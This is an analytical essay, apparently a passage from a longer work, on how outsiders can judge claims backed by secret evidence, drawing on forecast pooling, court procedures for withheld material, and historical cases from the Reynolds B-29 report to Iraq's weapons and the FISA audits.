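Here w is the weight on the insider. The outsider's odds are 0.25 (logarithm −1.39) and the insider's are 1.5 (logarithm 0.41). With equal weights, the logarithms average −0.49, which corresponds to odds of 0.61 and a probability of 38%.

| Weight on the insider (w) | Pooled estimate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 20% |
| 10% | 23% |
| 25% | 28% |
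| 50% | 38% |
| 75% | 49% |
| 100% | 60% |

The insider's record should set the weight. If both people's errors are independent and measured in log-odds, the best weight is:

w = outsider's error² / (outsider's error² + insider's error²)

If the insider and the outsider have the same typical error, the insider's forecast gets 50% of the weight. If the insider's typical error is half the outsider's, that weight rises to 80% and the pooled estimate is 51%. If it is twice the outsider's, the weight falls to 20% and the pooled estimate is 26%.

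An insider's interests call for a different correction if they slant forecasts in a predictable way. If events this insider called 60% likely have happened 40% of the time, the outsider should read "60%" as 40% before pooling, which gives 29% at equal weight. If the insider had a motive to play the danger down, the correction might go the other way. Reading "60%" as 75%, for example, gives 46%.

If an outsider knows that an insider has a motive to slant a forecast but not by how much, that uncertainty counts as extra error in the insider's forecast. If it triples the insider's squared error, the weight on the insider's forecast falls from 50% to 25%, and the combined estimate falls to 28%.

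Few insiders have a scored forecasting record, so an outsider usually has to rely on the records of similar speakers. The classified and public markets performed almost equally well, which supports giving insiders and public forecasters roughly equal weight on the kind of geopolitical event those markets covered. Company leaders' records justify giving them more than half the weight on what models will do within a year or so, once the outsider has lengthened their timelines. There is almost no comparable record for claims about the danger of a hidden system, so a weight of 10% or 25% is easier to defend.

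An average always falls between the two starting figures, and sometimes that is wrong. If an honest insider knows everything the outsider knows, has also read the file, and reasons as well as the outsider, the insider's forecast deserves full weight. If the outsider's 20% is little more than a guess, the outsider's error is large, and the same formula gives the insider more weight, even if the insider's record is mediocre.

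## How courts test evidence that one side may not see

Hardly anyone who appeals to secret information has had similar claims scored for accuracy, but an outsider can still ask whether someone with a reason to object has examined the facts. Judges have dealt with secret evidence for decades, because governments and companies often rely on material their opponents may not read. Court procedures differ in who sees the material and what the excluded side gets instead, and those choices largely determine which mistakes are found.

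### A judge reading alone

The simplest procedure is in camera review, in which a judge reads the withheld material in private. This review is usually also ex parte, meaning that one side gives the judge evidence or explanations that the other side doesn't see, so the excluded side gets only the ruling.

A judge who reads secret evidence alone can check whether it contains what officials say it does, such as an informant's name. This in camera review is a good test of whether the information exists but a weaker test of what it supports, because the judge hears only one side's explanation of it. A judge who had read Amazon's report on Fable 5 in June would have found the exploit code that Anthropic left out of its first statement. But the judge might never have learned that, according to Anthropic, a small, older model could write the same code. Anthropic found this by running tests that the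 government had no reason to propose.

Judges also have limited time. In *Vaughn v. Rosen* (1973), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., thought it unreasonable to expect a trial judge to study hundreds or thousands of pages as thoroughly as an interested party would. Appeal judges were in an even worse position, because trial judges often ruled in one sentence that an exemption from disclosure applied and left nothing to review.

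In *EPA v. Mink* (1973), the Supreme Court refused to review whether documents were properly classified when everyone agreed that the president had classified them. Congress changed the law the next year so that judges could examine classified records and decide whether officials had classified them properly. Judges still give a lot of weight to officials' predictions that disclosure would cause harm.

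### A list that commits the speaker

Robert Vaughn, a law professor, wanted the Civil Service Commission's evaluations of how federal agencies managed their staff. The Commission refused, citing three exemptions from the Freedom of Information Act. Its only evidence was an official's sworn statement that, in his opinion, the exemptions applied. Vaughn couldn't dispute this because he hadn't read the evaluations.

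The D.C. Circuit saw that the system encouraged agencies to claim exemptions too broadly, because they lost little by refusing a request and disclosure might embarrass them. An agency could also give a judge a huge volume of documents, point to a few passages that were clearly exempt, and hope the judge would approve withholding the rest.

The court's remedy was the Vaughn index, the kind of list that Protect Democracy received from the White House. The agency has to divide the documents into manageable parts and give a specific justification for withholding each part, without having to reveal the contents. The two sides can then drop the parts they agree on, and the judge rules on each of the others. If there is too much to read, the judge can appoint a special master, a neutral examiner who reads the documents.

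An index helps a judge catch overclaiming. The court called it "preposterous" to contend that every part of a document was equally exempt on every ground. The same doubt applies to the White House's listing of its seven-page AI framework under three exemptions. An index also makes random checks possible. If an agency has misdescribed 10 of 100 entries, a judge who checks 10 entries at random has a 67% chance of finding at least one of the errors, and a judge who checks 20 has a 90% chance.

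But the agency writes the descriptions, so how informative an index is depends on what the court requires. FOIA Wiki's *Vaughn Indices* describes coded versions, in which an agency explains a few categories of reason and then marks each document with a code. Codes save work in a case with thousands of deletions, but they give the reader less information about each document. In an opinion published by Justia, an appeals court found the FBI's explanation insufficiently detailed in a suit by the Church of Scientology over FBI files. An agency can also refuse to confirm or deny that records exist, which leaves outsiders without even a claim that they do. This is called a "Glomar response", after a CIA ship.

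Even a perfect index of withheld documents cannot show whether those documents justify a decision. Vaughn's dispute was only over whether he could read the evaluations.

### When the government must choose, and when it need not

Criminal defendants may need classified material to defend themselves. Some have also threatened to reveal secrets in court unless prosecutors dropped the charges, a tactic called graymail. Congress passed the Classified Information Procedures Act in 1980 to deal with both problems.

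Under the Act, defendants must give notice of any classified information they expect to reveal. The judge then holds a hearing to decide what the defendant may use. The hearing is private if the attorney general certifies that a public one would expose secrets. Prosecutors can propose replacing the classified information with a summary or a statement admitting the relevant facts. The judge may accept the substitute only if it gives the defendant substantially the same ability to mount a defense as the original would.

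Suppose the secret is which foreign agency supplied a recording. Replacing the agency's name with "an allied intelligence service" is fair if the dispute is over the recording's contents, but not if the defendant argues that this agency had a motive to forge it.

If the judge rejects every substitute and the attorney general still forbids disclosure, the judge normally dismisses the charges. The judge can instead drop some of the charges, strike a witness's testimony, or decide the disputed issue against the government. When a government abandons a prosecution to protect a file, outsiders have good evidence that it values the secret, but not that the file proves what officials say.

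The Act's weak point comes earlier, when prosecutors decide what to hand over. They can ask the judge, without the defense taking part, to let them delete or summarize classified material before the defense sees it. Defense lawyers with security clearances often see what remains, sometimes on condition that they don't share it with their client. A judge who doesn't know the defendant's story may not recognize that a deleted detail would have supported it.

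The Act covers only criminal cases. In civil suits, the government can invoke the state secrets privilege, whose modern form comes from *United States v. Reynolds* (1953). The head of the department must personally consider the matter and make a formal claim. The judge then decides whether there is a reasonable danger that disclosure would harm national security, and may do so without reading the evidence. If the claim succeeds, neither side may use the material.

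A case can sometimes continue without the secret evidence, but judges dismiss it if the plaintiff can't prove the claim without that evidence, if the defendant needs it for a valid defense, or if a trial would risk exposing it. In *Mohamed v. Jeppesen Dataplan*, five men said that a Boeing subsidiary had helped the CIA fly them to places where interrogators tortured them. A federal appeals court dismissed the suit in 2010 by six votes to five, before the company had answered the allegations.

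Here the government can keep its secret and have the case dismissed. The dismissal should barely change how much an outsider believes the plaintiffs' account, because the judges make no finding on what happened.

### An advocate who can see the file but cannot ask about it

British judges had a similar rule, public interest immunity, which removed sensitive material from a case altogether. Ministers complained that they had to settle damages claims they might have won, because their defense depended on files that could not be used in court. In 2011 the UK Supreme Court refused to let judges hear secret evidence in ordinary damages claims without Parliament's approval. Parliament gave it in the Justice and Security Act 2013, which extended closed hearings, used in some immigration cases since 1997, to most civil litigation in the higher courts.

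In a closed hearing, the judge considers evidence that the government relies on but won't show its opponent. The opponent and their own lawyers leave the room. A special advocate, a security-cleared lawyer who can read the secret evidence, stays to argue for the opponent.

JUSTICE, a British law reform group, argued in 2009 for abandoning secret evidence and strengthening the existing disclosure rules. The disagreement is over whether it is better to use poorly tested evidence or exclude it. Excluding secret evidence can defeat a true claim as easily as a false one, since files that would prove government misconduct are also secret.

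Ministers argued for the 2013 Act partly by showing the independent reviewer of terrorism laws secret material meant to prove that the courts needed closed hearings. According to a parliamentary committee's report published by the House of Lords, the Home Secretary refused to let special advocates see the material, and the committee said it remained unpersuaded. The committee's response was sensible, because the special advocates had the clearance and experience to judge the claim and were the readers most likely to find fault with it.

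A special advocate can talk freely with the excluded person until the government hands over the secret material, but needs permission to communicate after that. In *The Special Advocate* (UK Human Rights Blog, 2023), the barrister Angus McCullough quotes an example from Martin Chamberlain, a former special advocate who became a judge. If the state secretly alleged that a client had met a terrorist at a certain time, Chamberlain could not ask the client whether he was there, or why, so neither Chamberlain nor the court would learn of an alibi. Lord Bingham, a senior judge, compared the advocate's task to "taking blind shots at a hidden target".

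Special advocates can still find contradictions in the file, challenge the inferences officials draw, and argue that parts of the file could safely go to their client. In a Court of Appeal case over arms exports, for example, the Campaign Against Arms Trade needed secret material to rebut the courts' usual presumption that officials acted properly. It won, and Chamberlain, who had appeared for the campaign, thought it would probably have lost without a closed hearing.

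That success concerned how the government had reached its decision, which could be learned from its own papers. Closed hearings are least reliable when only the excluded person knows the missing fact. The Ministry of Justice's *Independent report on the operation of closed material procedure* (2022), by the retired judge Sir Duncan Ouseley, found only one case under the 2013 Act in which special advocates had called expert witnesses, and none in which an ordinary witness had testified for a claimant in a closed hearing.

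### The gist rule

Eleven men whom Britain had detained as suspected international terrorists took their case to the European Court of Human Rights. In *A. and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2009), the court accepted that a special advocate could partly make up for secrecy, but only if the detainee knew enough about the allegations to give the advocate useful instructions.

The court then applied that test to each detainee. Some had received specific allegations, such as meetings with named suspects at stated times and places, and could have offered an alibi. Two others knew that officials accused them of raising money for terrorists. One had seen evidence of large sums moving through a bank account, and the other had seen evidence that he had helped raise money through fraud. But the evidence linking the money to terrorism was secret, so they couldn't challenge that crucial link. The court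 found their hearings unfair.

In *Secretary of State for the Home Department v AF* (2009), decided four months later, the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, applied the ruling. AF was under a control order, which restricted his liberty because the Home Secretary had reasonable grounds to suspect him of involvement in terrorism. Ouseley, then a High Court judge, had found that the essence of the case against AF was secret and that AF didn't know what it was, but thought the special advocates had protected him well enough.

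Nine judges unanimously rejected some lawyers' argument that disclosure made no difference when the secret evidence was so strong that no answer could succeed. Macdonald (2009), in *New Judgment*, summarized the ruling as making an order unlawful if it rests solely or decisively on material of which the person has not received even a summary, or "gist". Lord Phillips recalled an older judge's warning that supposedly unanswerable charges had sometimes turned out to have complete answers. A judge who has heard only one side is badly placed to tell which charges these are.

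Under the gist rule, the government must tell the person the allegation in enough detail to answer it, but may still withhold its sources, according to the Law Gazette's *Closed material*. Lord Hoffmann reluctantly accepted the European court's ruling, though he thought it was wrong and feared it might destroy the control order system. He worried that in some cases even a summary would reveal how the government got its information, which would force ministers to choose between exposing a source and freeing a dangerous suspect.

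McCullough told Parliament that by February 2010 the government had abandoned two of the three control orders in the AF case (transcript in Andy Worthington's *Control Orders*, 2010). Outsiders couldn't tell whether the evidence had been weaker than ministers implied or ministers had thought the sources too valuable to risk. But Baroness Hale, one of the judges, had said in an earlier case that authorities under pressure often find they can disclose more than they first thought.

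People don't always have a right to a gist of the other side's secret evidence. In 2011 the UK Supreme Court held that an immigration officer suing over his suspension had no automatic right to one, partly because his liberty was not at stake. By that reasoning, a company that loses a product could expect to be told less than a person under a control order.

The Supreme Court of Canada reached a similar principle in *Charkaoui v. Canada*. European judges had praised a Canadian procedure in which a security-cleared lawyer cross-examined the government's witnesses, and Lord Hoffmann thought Britain had copied it exactly. By 2007, however, Canada was using "security certificates" to detain and deport foreigners without such a lawyer. A judge read the secret evidence alone and gave the person a summary. Adil Charkaoui, a Moroccan accused of links to al-Qaeda, challenged this procedure, and the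 court unanimously struck it down. The court reasoned that a judge cannot stay neutral and also supply the challenge and counter-evidence that an informed opponent would bring.

The court gave Parliament a year to change the law, and Parliament created special advocates. When a judge later ordered the government to disclose more of its case against Charkaoui, ministers withdrew evidence, and the Federal Court quashed his certificate in 2009.

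A gist can be specific and still be false. The EU's highest court dealt with this problem in its 2013 ruling known as *Kadi II*. The EU had frozen the assets of Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, because a United Nations committee had put him on a sanctions list. The committee had supplied a summary of its reasons, and the judges found most of them detailed enough for Kadi to answer, which he had done. But the EU had produced no evidence that the reasons were true, so the court upheld a lower court's decision to annul the freeze.

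Under *Kadi II*, the authority must show that its reasons are well founded, and the accused person doesn't have to disprove them. If security prevents disclosure, the judges must see the evidence themselves and decide how much weight it deserves, given that the accused couldn't comment on it. If the authority doesn't show them the evidence, they rely on what it has disclosed.

### The special advocates' complaints

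Parliament required a review of the 2013 Act after five years, and the government commissioned it more than two and a half years late. Ouseley's brief for the review excluded the question of whether closed hearings should exist. He was well informed, but he had presided over the tribunal that pioneered them.

The special advocates' main complaint was that they could hardly take instructions from their clients once they had read the secret evidence. Even permitted messages had to pass a security check. The advocates told Ouseley that officials often blocked messages that revealed something about the merits of the secret case, and were more likely to block optimistic messages than pessimistic ones. If so, claimants got a skewed picture of their own cases. The advocates also said that government lawyers tended to withhold whole documents by default and leave the advocates to argue for each release,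 so clients had less to comment on before contact was cut off.

Ouseley answered that on many secret issues a claimant could give no useful instructions anyway. This is fair when the question is how officials reasoned, but it doesn't answer Chamberlain's example of the alibi. The review recommended that the rules of court recognize an existing confidential channel for vetted messages, and that advocates and officials be able to agree on messages without asking a judge. It did not propose letting advocates question their clients freely.

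Ouseley conceded more on settlements. None of the damages claims had gone to trial, and all but one had settled, often after the disclosure argument ended but before the government had to release anything. Government lawyers knew how strong the secret evidence was, but the claimant's own lawyers had to negotiate without knowing. He recommended that special advocates be allowed to attend mediation. The UK Government rejected this in *Closed material procedure* (2024), arguing that mediation generally dealt only with open matters and that an advocate's presence might endanger secrets.

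The Law Gazette reported that the ministry was taking forward 16 of Ouseley's 20 recommendations. McCullough (2024), in *Washed-up*, found the commitments vague about timing and concrete steps. The UK Human Rights Blog's *Secret Justice* (2024) reported that six weeks before the response, 25 special advocates, a majority of those practising in England, Wales and Northern Ireland, had said they could not in good conscience take new cases. They complained of poor support, and their pay scale had not changed since 2001.

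McCullough wrote in the UK Human Rights Blog's *Secret Justice Review* (2021) that the government also did not publish its own submission to the review, although the special advocates saw nothing sensitive in it and nobody had told them otherwise. If a party habitually withholds harmless papers, outsiders have a reason to discount its later claims that papers are dangerous.

The special advocates had read the evidence and had plenty of complaints, yet they did not accuse the government of seeking closed hearings baselessly or to cover up wrongdoing. This was Ouseley's better argument that the government wasn't misusing the hearings. He also pointed out that judges had refused very few requests for them, but judges who approved everything would have produced the same record.

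The more often a court procedure would uphold a bad claim, the less a ruling for the government should move an outsider. Suppose an outsider starts out 50% confident that the government's claim is good. The rates at which each procedure upholds bad claims are invented here, but their order follows from what each procedure lets an opponent do.

| Procedure | Upholds a sound claim | Upholds an unsound claim | Outsider's belief after the claim is upheld |
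|---|---|---|---|
| Judge reading alone | 95% | 80% | 54% |
| Special advocate, no gist | 95% | 60% | 61% |
| Special advocate and gist | 90% | 30% | 75% |
| Ordinary open trial | 90% | 10% | 90% |

Real rates can replace these guesses only if someone eventually opens the files. Ouseley opposed publishing closed judgments even once they had become harmless, because parties might try to reopen their cases and he thought the gain marginal. That undervalues what outsiders would learn. A few dozen opened judgments could show how often secret evidence had held up, and judges would write closed judgments knowing that critics would one day read them.

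### Trade secrets and supervised inspection

Companies in litigation can rarely avoid disclosure by claiming trade secrecy. Instead, judges issue protective orders, which let the other side see confidential material but forbid it to use or reveal the material outside the case. A judge can punish anyone who violates the order.

For the most sensitive material, the order may let only the opponent's outside lawyers and approved experts see it. The opponent's own engineers are excluded because they couldn't be expected to forget a rival's design when they went back to work. As a result, the lawyers and experts may miss errors that only those engineers would spot. But unlike special advocates, the lawyers can keep talking to their client about everything except the secret, and can hire experts to investigate what they find.

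Source code usually gets stricter treatment. Reviewers typically read it on a computer with no internet connection, in a room the code's owner supervises, and may print only short extracts. They can catch code that doesn't do what the owner says it does, but they will miss a lot if the owner limits their time, their tools or what is on the computer.

In *State v. Pickett*, a New Jersey appeals court considered how closely a murder defendant, Corey Pickett, needed to inspect the software used against him. Prosecutors relied on TrueAllele, which estimates how likely it is that a DNA mixture includes a particular person's DNA. Its maker, Cybergenetics, offered Pickett's experts a supervised look at some 170,000 lines of code. They could take handwritten notes but would be liable for $1 million if they breached confidentiality. The prosecution argued that published studies had already validated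 the program, but people connected to Cybergenetics had written many of them.

In 2021 the court ordered disclosure of the code under a protective order, reasoning that this would protect both the company's property and Pickett's right to a defense. Independent reviewers had already found problems in other DNA software. One found that a program developed for New York City's crime laboratory dropped some data in a way its published descriptions didn't mention. Tests of a program's outputs can miss a fault that appears only in unusual samples, and a defendant's sample may be unusual.

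The New York Times's copyright suit against OpenAI, filed in 2023, shows what can go wrong when the owner of the evidence controls its inspection. The newspaper's lawyers and experts searched OpenAI's training data on machines that the company controlled. In November 2024, after more than 150 hours of searching, OpenAI engineers erased search results stored on one machine. The company recovered much of the data but not the file names and folder structure, so the newspaper couldn't use it to trace where its articles had been used. Its lawyers said they had no reason to think the erasure was deliberate. OpenAI blamed a settings change the plaintiffs had requested.

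The parties also fought over who would choose the evidence. OpenAI had offered a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations, but then proposed to search the sample itself and hand over only the conversations that appeared relevant. It said that more than 99.99% were irrelevant to the case and that users deserved privacy. A magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample with identifying details removed, and a district judge upheld the order in January 2026. Measuring how often ChatGPT reproduced news articles required the full sample, because a count of relevant conversations means little without the total.

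### What an outsider can borrow

An outsider can ask for an itemized list of withheld evidence without going to court. A company that says its safety tests justify a release can state how many it ran, when, who ran them, which results it is withholding, and why. An agency can give the same details about its reports. An unpublished test on the list can embarrass the speaker later, so a list is harder to fake than a general assurance. But only a court or a regulator with legal powers can require such a list or punish omissions.

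Anyone can also ask for a gist, and a good gist is one the accused party could answer. When officials cited a "national security threat" in June, Anthropic had nothing to rebut. "The model wrote code exploiting a known flaw" would have been enough for the company to run the same task on other models, which it eventually did. Following *Kadi II*, the outsider should then ask whether anyone has seen evidence for the gist. If the speaker won't supply a gist, a court can overturn the decision, but outsiders can only give the claim less weight.

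It is harder to arrange for an adversary to see the evidence. The reviewer should have read the whole file and have some reason to want the claim to be false, because a neutral reader may not be enough. The Omagh Bombing Inquiry (2025), which is examining a 1998 bombing in Northern Ireland, heard applications for special advocates even though its own lawyers had promised to pursue the truth in closed hearings. A speaker can voluntarily give an adversary access under a confidentiality agreement, but then the speaker picks the reviewer and writes the terms, as Cybergenetics tried to do. A judge can impose both the reviewer and the terms. Outsiders should ask whether the reviewer could question the accused party after reading the file, and whether the reviewer was free to disagree publicly.

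If a speaker refuses all of these, an outsider can draw an adverse inference, which means treating the refusal as evidence against the claim. The strength of that evidence depends on what was requested. Suppose 20% of speakers with sound claims and 70% of those with unsound claims would refuse to let a cleared critic read the file. A refusal would then lower an outsider's confidence in the claim from 50% to 22%. If the outsider instead demands full publication, which 90% of the sound speakers and 95% of the unsound ones would refuse, a refusal lowers that confidence only to 49%. Critics who demand full publication are therefore wrong to treat a refusal as an admission.

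Anyone can draw the inference, but imposing consequences on the speaker usually takes legal power. A criminal judge can dismiss the charges, and a British judge can stop ministers from relying on material they won't disclose, but a citizen or forecaster can only believe the claim less.

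## What was found when secret claims were later opened

Outsiders can learn how often secret claims are sound only from cases where someone eventually saw the evidence. This happens when governments declassify files, newspapers print leaks, or auditors check sworn statements against the documents behind them. Each case shows both the claim and the evidence, but the cases that come to light are far from a fair sample.

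### The B-29 accident report

The US Supreme Court established the modern state secrets privilege in a case over an accident report that no judge had read. On October 6, 1948, an Air Force B-29 bomber testing secret electronic equipment caught fire and crashed at Waycross, Georgia, killing nine of the 13 people on board. The widows of three civilian engineers sued and asked for the accident report. The Air Force's senior lawyer swore that releasing it would seriously hamper national security, flying safety and the development of secret equipment, but he offered to let the three surviving crew members testify about anything unclassified.

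The trial judge ordered the government to let him read the report. The government refused, so he ruled for the widows. The U.S. Supreme Court overturned that judgment in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), and the widows settled for 75% of what the judge had awarded them.

In 2000 Judith Palya Loether, the daughter of one of the engineers, learned online that the government had declassified its old accident records and ordered the file. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, the file mentioned secret electronic gear without giving any detail, and otherwise described negligence, with mistakes by the base commander, the mechanics and the crew. The families went back to court, arguing that the Air Force had lied.

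The crash victims' families lost in the Third Circuit's *Herring v. United States* (2005). To reopen a case that old, they had to prove deliberate fraud with "clear, unequivocal and convincing evidence". The Secretary of the Air Force had objected in 1950 to revealing the aircraft's mission "or information concerning its operation or performance". The judges thought that "its" could refer to the bomber as well as to the equipment on board, and the widows' lawyers had read it that way at the time. A report on why a B-29 crashed contains information about how a B-29 works, so the claim had a truthful reading. The judges added that the report named the electronics squadron and the altitude the mission required, and that nobody could now tell what would have interested a Soviet spy.

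That ruling is weak evidence that the secrecy was justified. Suppose courts using this standard would reject every accusation against honest officials and 90% of those against dishonest ones. A rejection would then raise an outsider's confidence in the officials' honesty only from 50% to 53%. Honest officials can also claim too much secrecy. The Soviet Union had already copied the B-29 from bombers that landed there in 1944, so its basic design was barely secret by 1950. A judge who had read the report could have blacked out the squadron and the altitude and given the widows the pages about the fire.

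### Griswold's eleven items

In June 1971 newspapers began printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret 47-volume Defense Department history of US decisions on Vietnam leaked by the analyst Daniel Ellsberg. The Nixon administration sued to stop publication. In the Supreme Court, Solicitor General Erwin Griswold filed a secret brief listing 11 items whose release, he said, would cause irreparable damage to national security. The Court ruled against the government by six votes to three and the newspapers went on printing, so outsiders could see whether the damage followed.

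The National Security Archive's *The Secret Briefs and the Secret Evidence* compares each item in Solicitor General Erwin Griswold's secret Pentagon Papers brief with the documents. Griswold first objected to the release of four volumes about peace negotiations, which Ellsberg had never leaked because he feared giving the administration an excuse to break off the talks. Griswold also warned that these volumes contained remarks offensive to allies with troops in Vietnam. The version the government released in 1978 mentions Australia five times, South Korea twice and Thailand once in over 1,000 pages, and none of the remarks is derogatory. He warned that the papers referred to CIA agents still active in Southeast Asia, but the only clandestine officer they identified had left the agency. He also objected to a footnote about the weapons Russia could send to North Vietnam. Government censors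 later deleted it from one page of their own published edition but left an identical note on another.

The Archive campaigns against excessive secrecy, and it wrote with hindsight. The government said in 1971 that it did not know which volumes had leaked, so its lawyers had some reason to prepare for the worst. But Griswold later reached much the same view as the Archive, writing in The Washington Post in 1989 that he had never seen any trace of a threat to national security from the publication, and that officials who classify documents worry mainly about embarrassment. Because he had reason to defend his own brief, his statement is stronger evidence than his opponents' criticism.

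The Air Force and Griswold were both arguing to keep information secret. Their cases suggest that officials exaggerate the harm of disclosure, but are weaker evidence on whether officials are right when they use secret information to justify an action. The best-known test of that is the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

### Iraq's weapons

In October 2002 the US intelligence agencies said in a classified estimate that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear weapons program. The Bush administration gave such weapons as a main reason for invading in March 2003. The public saw a shortened version of the estimate, but the sources and most of the raw reports stayed secret.

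After the invasion, American inspectors searched Iraq and found no stockpiles of biological weapons, no substantial stockpiles of chemical weapons, and no evidence that Iraq had tried to restart its nuclear program after 1991. In 2005 the WMD Commission, appointed by President Bush and chaired by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb, concluded that the intelligence agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their prewar judgments. About the only thing they got right was that Iraq had missiles with a longer range than the United Nations allowed.

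Finding no weapons stockpiles in Iraq didn't show whether the agencies had reasoned badly or had reasoned well from misleading evidence. In 2004 the Senate Intelligence Committee compared the estimate with the reports it was based on. *Iraq Intelligence Failures* (Kerr, 2004) reports the committee's finding that the main judgments "either overstated, or were not supported by, the underlying intelligence reporting". The claim that the intelligence supported the estimate was therefore wrong even judged by what the agencies already had in their files. The biological weapons case rested mainly on one informant, code-named Curveball, who had made his story up. Some officials had begun to doubt him in late 2002, before the war.

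The claim also became stronger as it passed from the agencies to the public. According to the commission, the agencies had not made clear how much of their analysis was assumption. The public version of the estimate left out caveats and dissents that officials with clearance could read. Arms Control Today's *Senate Committee Completes Iraq Intel Probe* describes a later inquiry which found that some inaccurate statements by administration officials had no basis in the agencies' judgments. In early 2003, a member of the public could not have separated what the informant said from what the analysts assumed or the politicians added.

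### A warning that came true

Secret intelligence about Russia's plans for Ukraine proved much more accurate. In December 2021, US officials told reporters that Russia was planning an offensive with up to 175,000 troops. On February 18, 2022, President Biden said he was convinced that Vladimir Putin had decided to invade and would attack Kyiv. Moscow denied planning an invasion, and some European governments doubted the US warnings. Russia invaded on February 24.

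Outsiders had better grounds to believe US warnings that Russia would invade Ukraine than they'd had to believe the claims about Iraq. Commercial satellite photographs showed the troops gathering, so anyone could check part of the claim. Officials had also predicted an invasion within weeks, so a false alarm would soon have embarrassed them. The embarrassment would have been limited, though, because they were also trying to prevent the invasion and could have credited their warnings if Russia had stayed out. Secretary of State Antony Blinken told the UN Security Council that he would be relieved if Russia changed course and proved the predictions wrong.

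Other parts of the American account held up less well. In early February, a State Department spokesman said that Russia was preparing to film a fake attack as a pretext. When a reporter asked for evidence, the spokesman answered that he had just given declassified information. Nothing as elaborate as the film he described ever appeared, so outsiders can't tell whether officials were mistaken or whether the publicity put Moscow off. US officials also feared that Kyiv would fall within days, but it did not. Spies could uncover Russia's plans, but officials had to predict how the fighting would go. France's military chief later acknowledged that French intelligence had expected the toll of an invasion to deter Russia. It had judged Putin's intentions by the likely outcome and got them wrong.

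### Secret evidence at Guantánamo

These famous cases are weak evidence of how often secret claims fail, because they are not a representative sample. Judges have examined secret evidence in a larger set of cases, brought by terrorism suspects whom the US military held at Guantánamo Bay, Cuba. In June 2008, the Supreme Court ruled in *Boumediene v. Bush* that these prisoners could petition for habeas corpus, which means asking a judge to decide whether the government has lawful grounds to hold them. Their lawyers had security clearances and could see much of the classified evidence.

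Eight days later, the D.C. Circuit's *Parhat v. Gates* (2008) showed how weak that evidence could be. Huzaifa Parhat, a member of the mostly Muslim Uighur minority in western China, had fled to a Uighur camp in Afghanistan. A military tribunal had classed him as an enemy combatant because of supposed ties to a Uighur group that the tribunal linked to al-Qaeda and the Taliban. Nobody alleged that he had ever fought the United States. The main evidence about the group came from four classified intelligence documents, which described events as having "reportedly" happened and almost never named the source.

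The government argued that several of these assertions were reliable because at least three documents contained them. The judges compared this argument to Lewis Carroll's poem *The Hunting of the Snark*, in which a character insists that anything he says three times is true. Many of the assertions used identical wording, so the later documents might have copied the earlier ones. Parhat had also credibly argued that some came originally from the Chinese government, which was not a neutral source on Uighurs.

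The government also argued that the State and Defense Departments would not have put unreliable statements in intelligence documents. The D.C. Circuit judges thought accepting this would come close to treating anything the government said as true. They had reason to doubt the statements, because the tribunal had been able to check only two against outside information, and it had questioned one and doubted the other. The court wanted enough information, perhaps in a summary, to judge how reliable the sources were, but it did not insist that the government name them. It ordered the government to release Parhat, transfer him or hold a new hearing.

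Worthington's *Guantánamo and Habeas Corpus* (2010) counted 37 wins for prisoners in the first 51 habeas cases on which trial judges ruled. *No Hearing Habeas* (Denbeaux, Hafetz and colleagues, 2012) counted 20 wins in 34 cases over the same period, leaving out 17 cases brought by Uighurs because the government had conceded them. Worthington is a journalist who campaigned against the prison and Denbeaux represented detainees, but the two tallies agree once the Uighur cases are added back.

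| Cases | Prisoners won | Share |
|---|---|---|
| To July 2010, with the Uighurs | 37 of 51 | 73% |
| To July 2010, without the Uighurs | 20 of 34 | 59% |
| The same 34, minus wins undone on appeal by May 2012 | 15 of 34 | 44% |
| After July 2010 | 1 of 12 | 8% |
| The same 12, minus the win undone on appeal | 0 of 12 | 0% |

The rate collapsed after *Al-Adahi v. Obama*, in which the appeals court reversed a prisoner's win in July 2010. It faulted the trial judge for discarding the government's evidence one piece at a time instead of weighing it all together. The court had a point, but a judge can weigh evidence together correctly only by knowing where each piece came from. Four independent pieces of evidence, each with a likelihood ratio of only 2, have a combined ratio of 16 and would raise a judge's belief from 20% to 80%. But if all four come from the same informant, as the repeated assertions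 in Parhat's case may have, the combined ratio stays at 2 and the belief rises only to 33%.

Denbeaux and colleagues also tracked the government's four most common allegations, such as staying in a suspect guesthouse or attending a training camp. Judges rejected 40% of them before *Al-Adahi* and 14% afterwards. They rejected the gravest allegation, that the prisoner had committed a hostile act, in eight of 16 cases before and one of seven after. But they accepted it about as often in both periods (44% and 43%), while the share of cases in which they did not rule on it grew. With only seven later cases, this may be chance, but the new standard does not seem to have made judges more likely to accept this allegation.

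Benjamin Wittes, editor of the national security site Lawfare, objected in *Comments on the New Seton Hall Report* (2012) that a falling win rate does not show that the appeals court was wrong, since many of the men may really have been more likely than not part of enemy forces. That is fair, and it is also a reason not to read too much into the 59%. The government had to show only that its case was more likely true than not, so a judge who thought a prisoner 45% likely to belong to al-Qaeda should have freed him. A win meant that the secret evidence fell short of a fairly low bar, not that the man was innocent.

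### Auditing the surveillance applications

When the FBI wants to wiretap a suspected spy or terrorist inside the United States, it applies to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which hears only from the government. Unlike the Guantánamo prisoners, the target has no lawyer in the proceeding and usually never finds out about the wiretap. To keep these applications accurate, the FBI requires agents to compile a "Woods file" with a document supporting every fact in the application.

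In December 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general reported on four applications to wiretap Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. The inspector general found 17 significant errors or omissions, according to WABE's *Justice Department IG Finds Widespread Problems With FBI's FISA Applications*. The Department then conceded that at least two of the four applications had lacked sufficient grounds.

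DOJ OIG's *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Execution of Its Woods Procedures* (2021) then examined whether Page's case was typical. Auditors visited eight field offices and picked 29 of the 3,399 applications the FBI had made over five years to search or wiretap "US persons", a legal category made up mainly of citizens and permanent residents. The FBI could not find the original Woods file for four of them. The other 25 all contained apparent errors or poorly supported facts, about 20 per application on average.

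The FBI and the Department then checked all 29 applications and reported 209 errors to the court, in 27 of them. They judged four errors, in three applications, to be material, meaning capable of influencing the court's decision. In one, agents had written that a target expressed support for an organization but left out evidence that the target had done so to provoke the police. The Department maintained that none of the errors undermined the grounds for surveillance.

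Lawfare described the mistakes as mostly technical, and many were, such as wrong dates. But the Department was judging its own work. In 30 instances, its lawyers reported an error to the court that FBI field staff had insisted was not one. In another, a field office dismissed an omission as "subjective", but the lawyers later classified it as material. The auditors also checked only whether the files supported what agents had written, not whether agents had left out relevant facts. An application based entirely on selectively chosen evidence could therefore pass, and omissions were a large part of what went wrong with Page's application.

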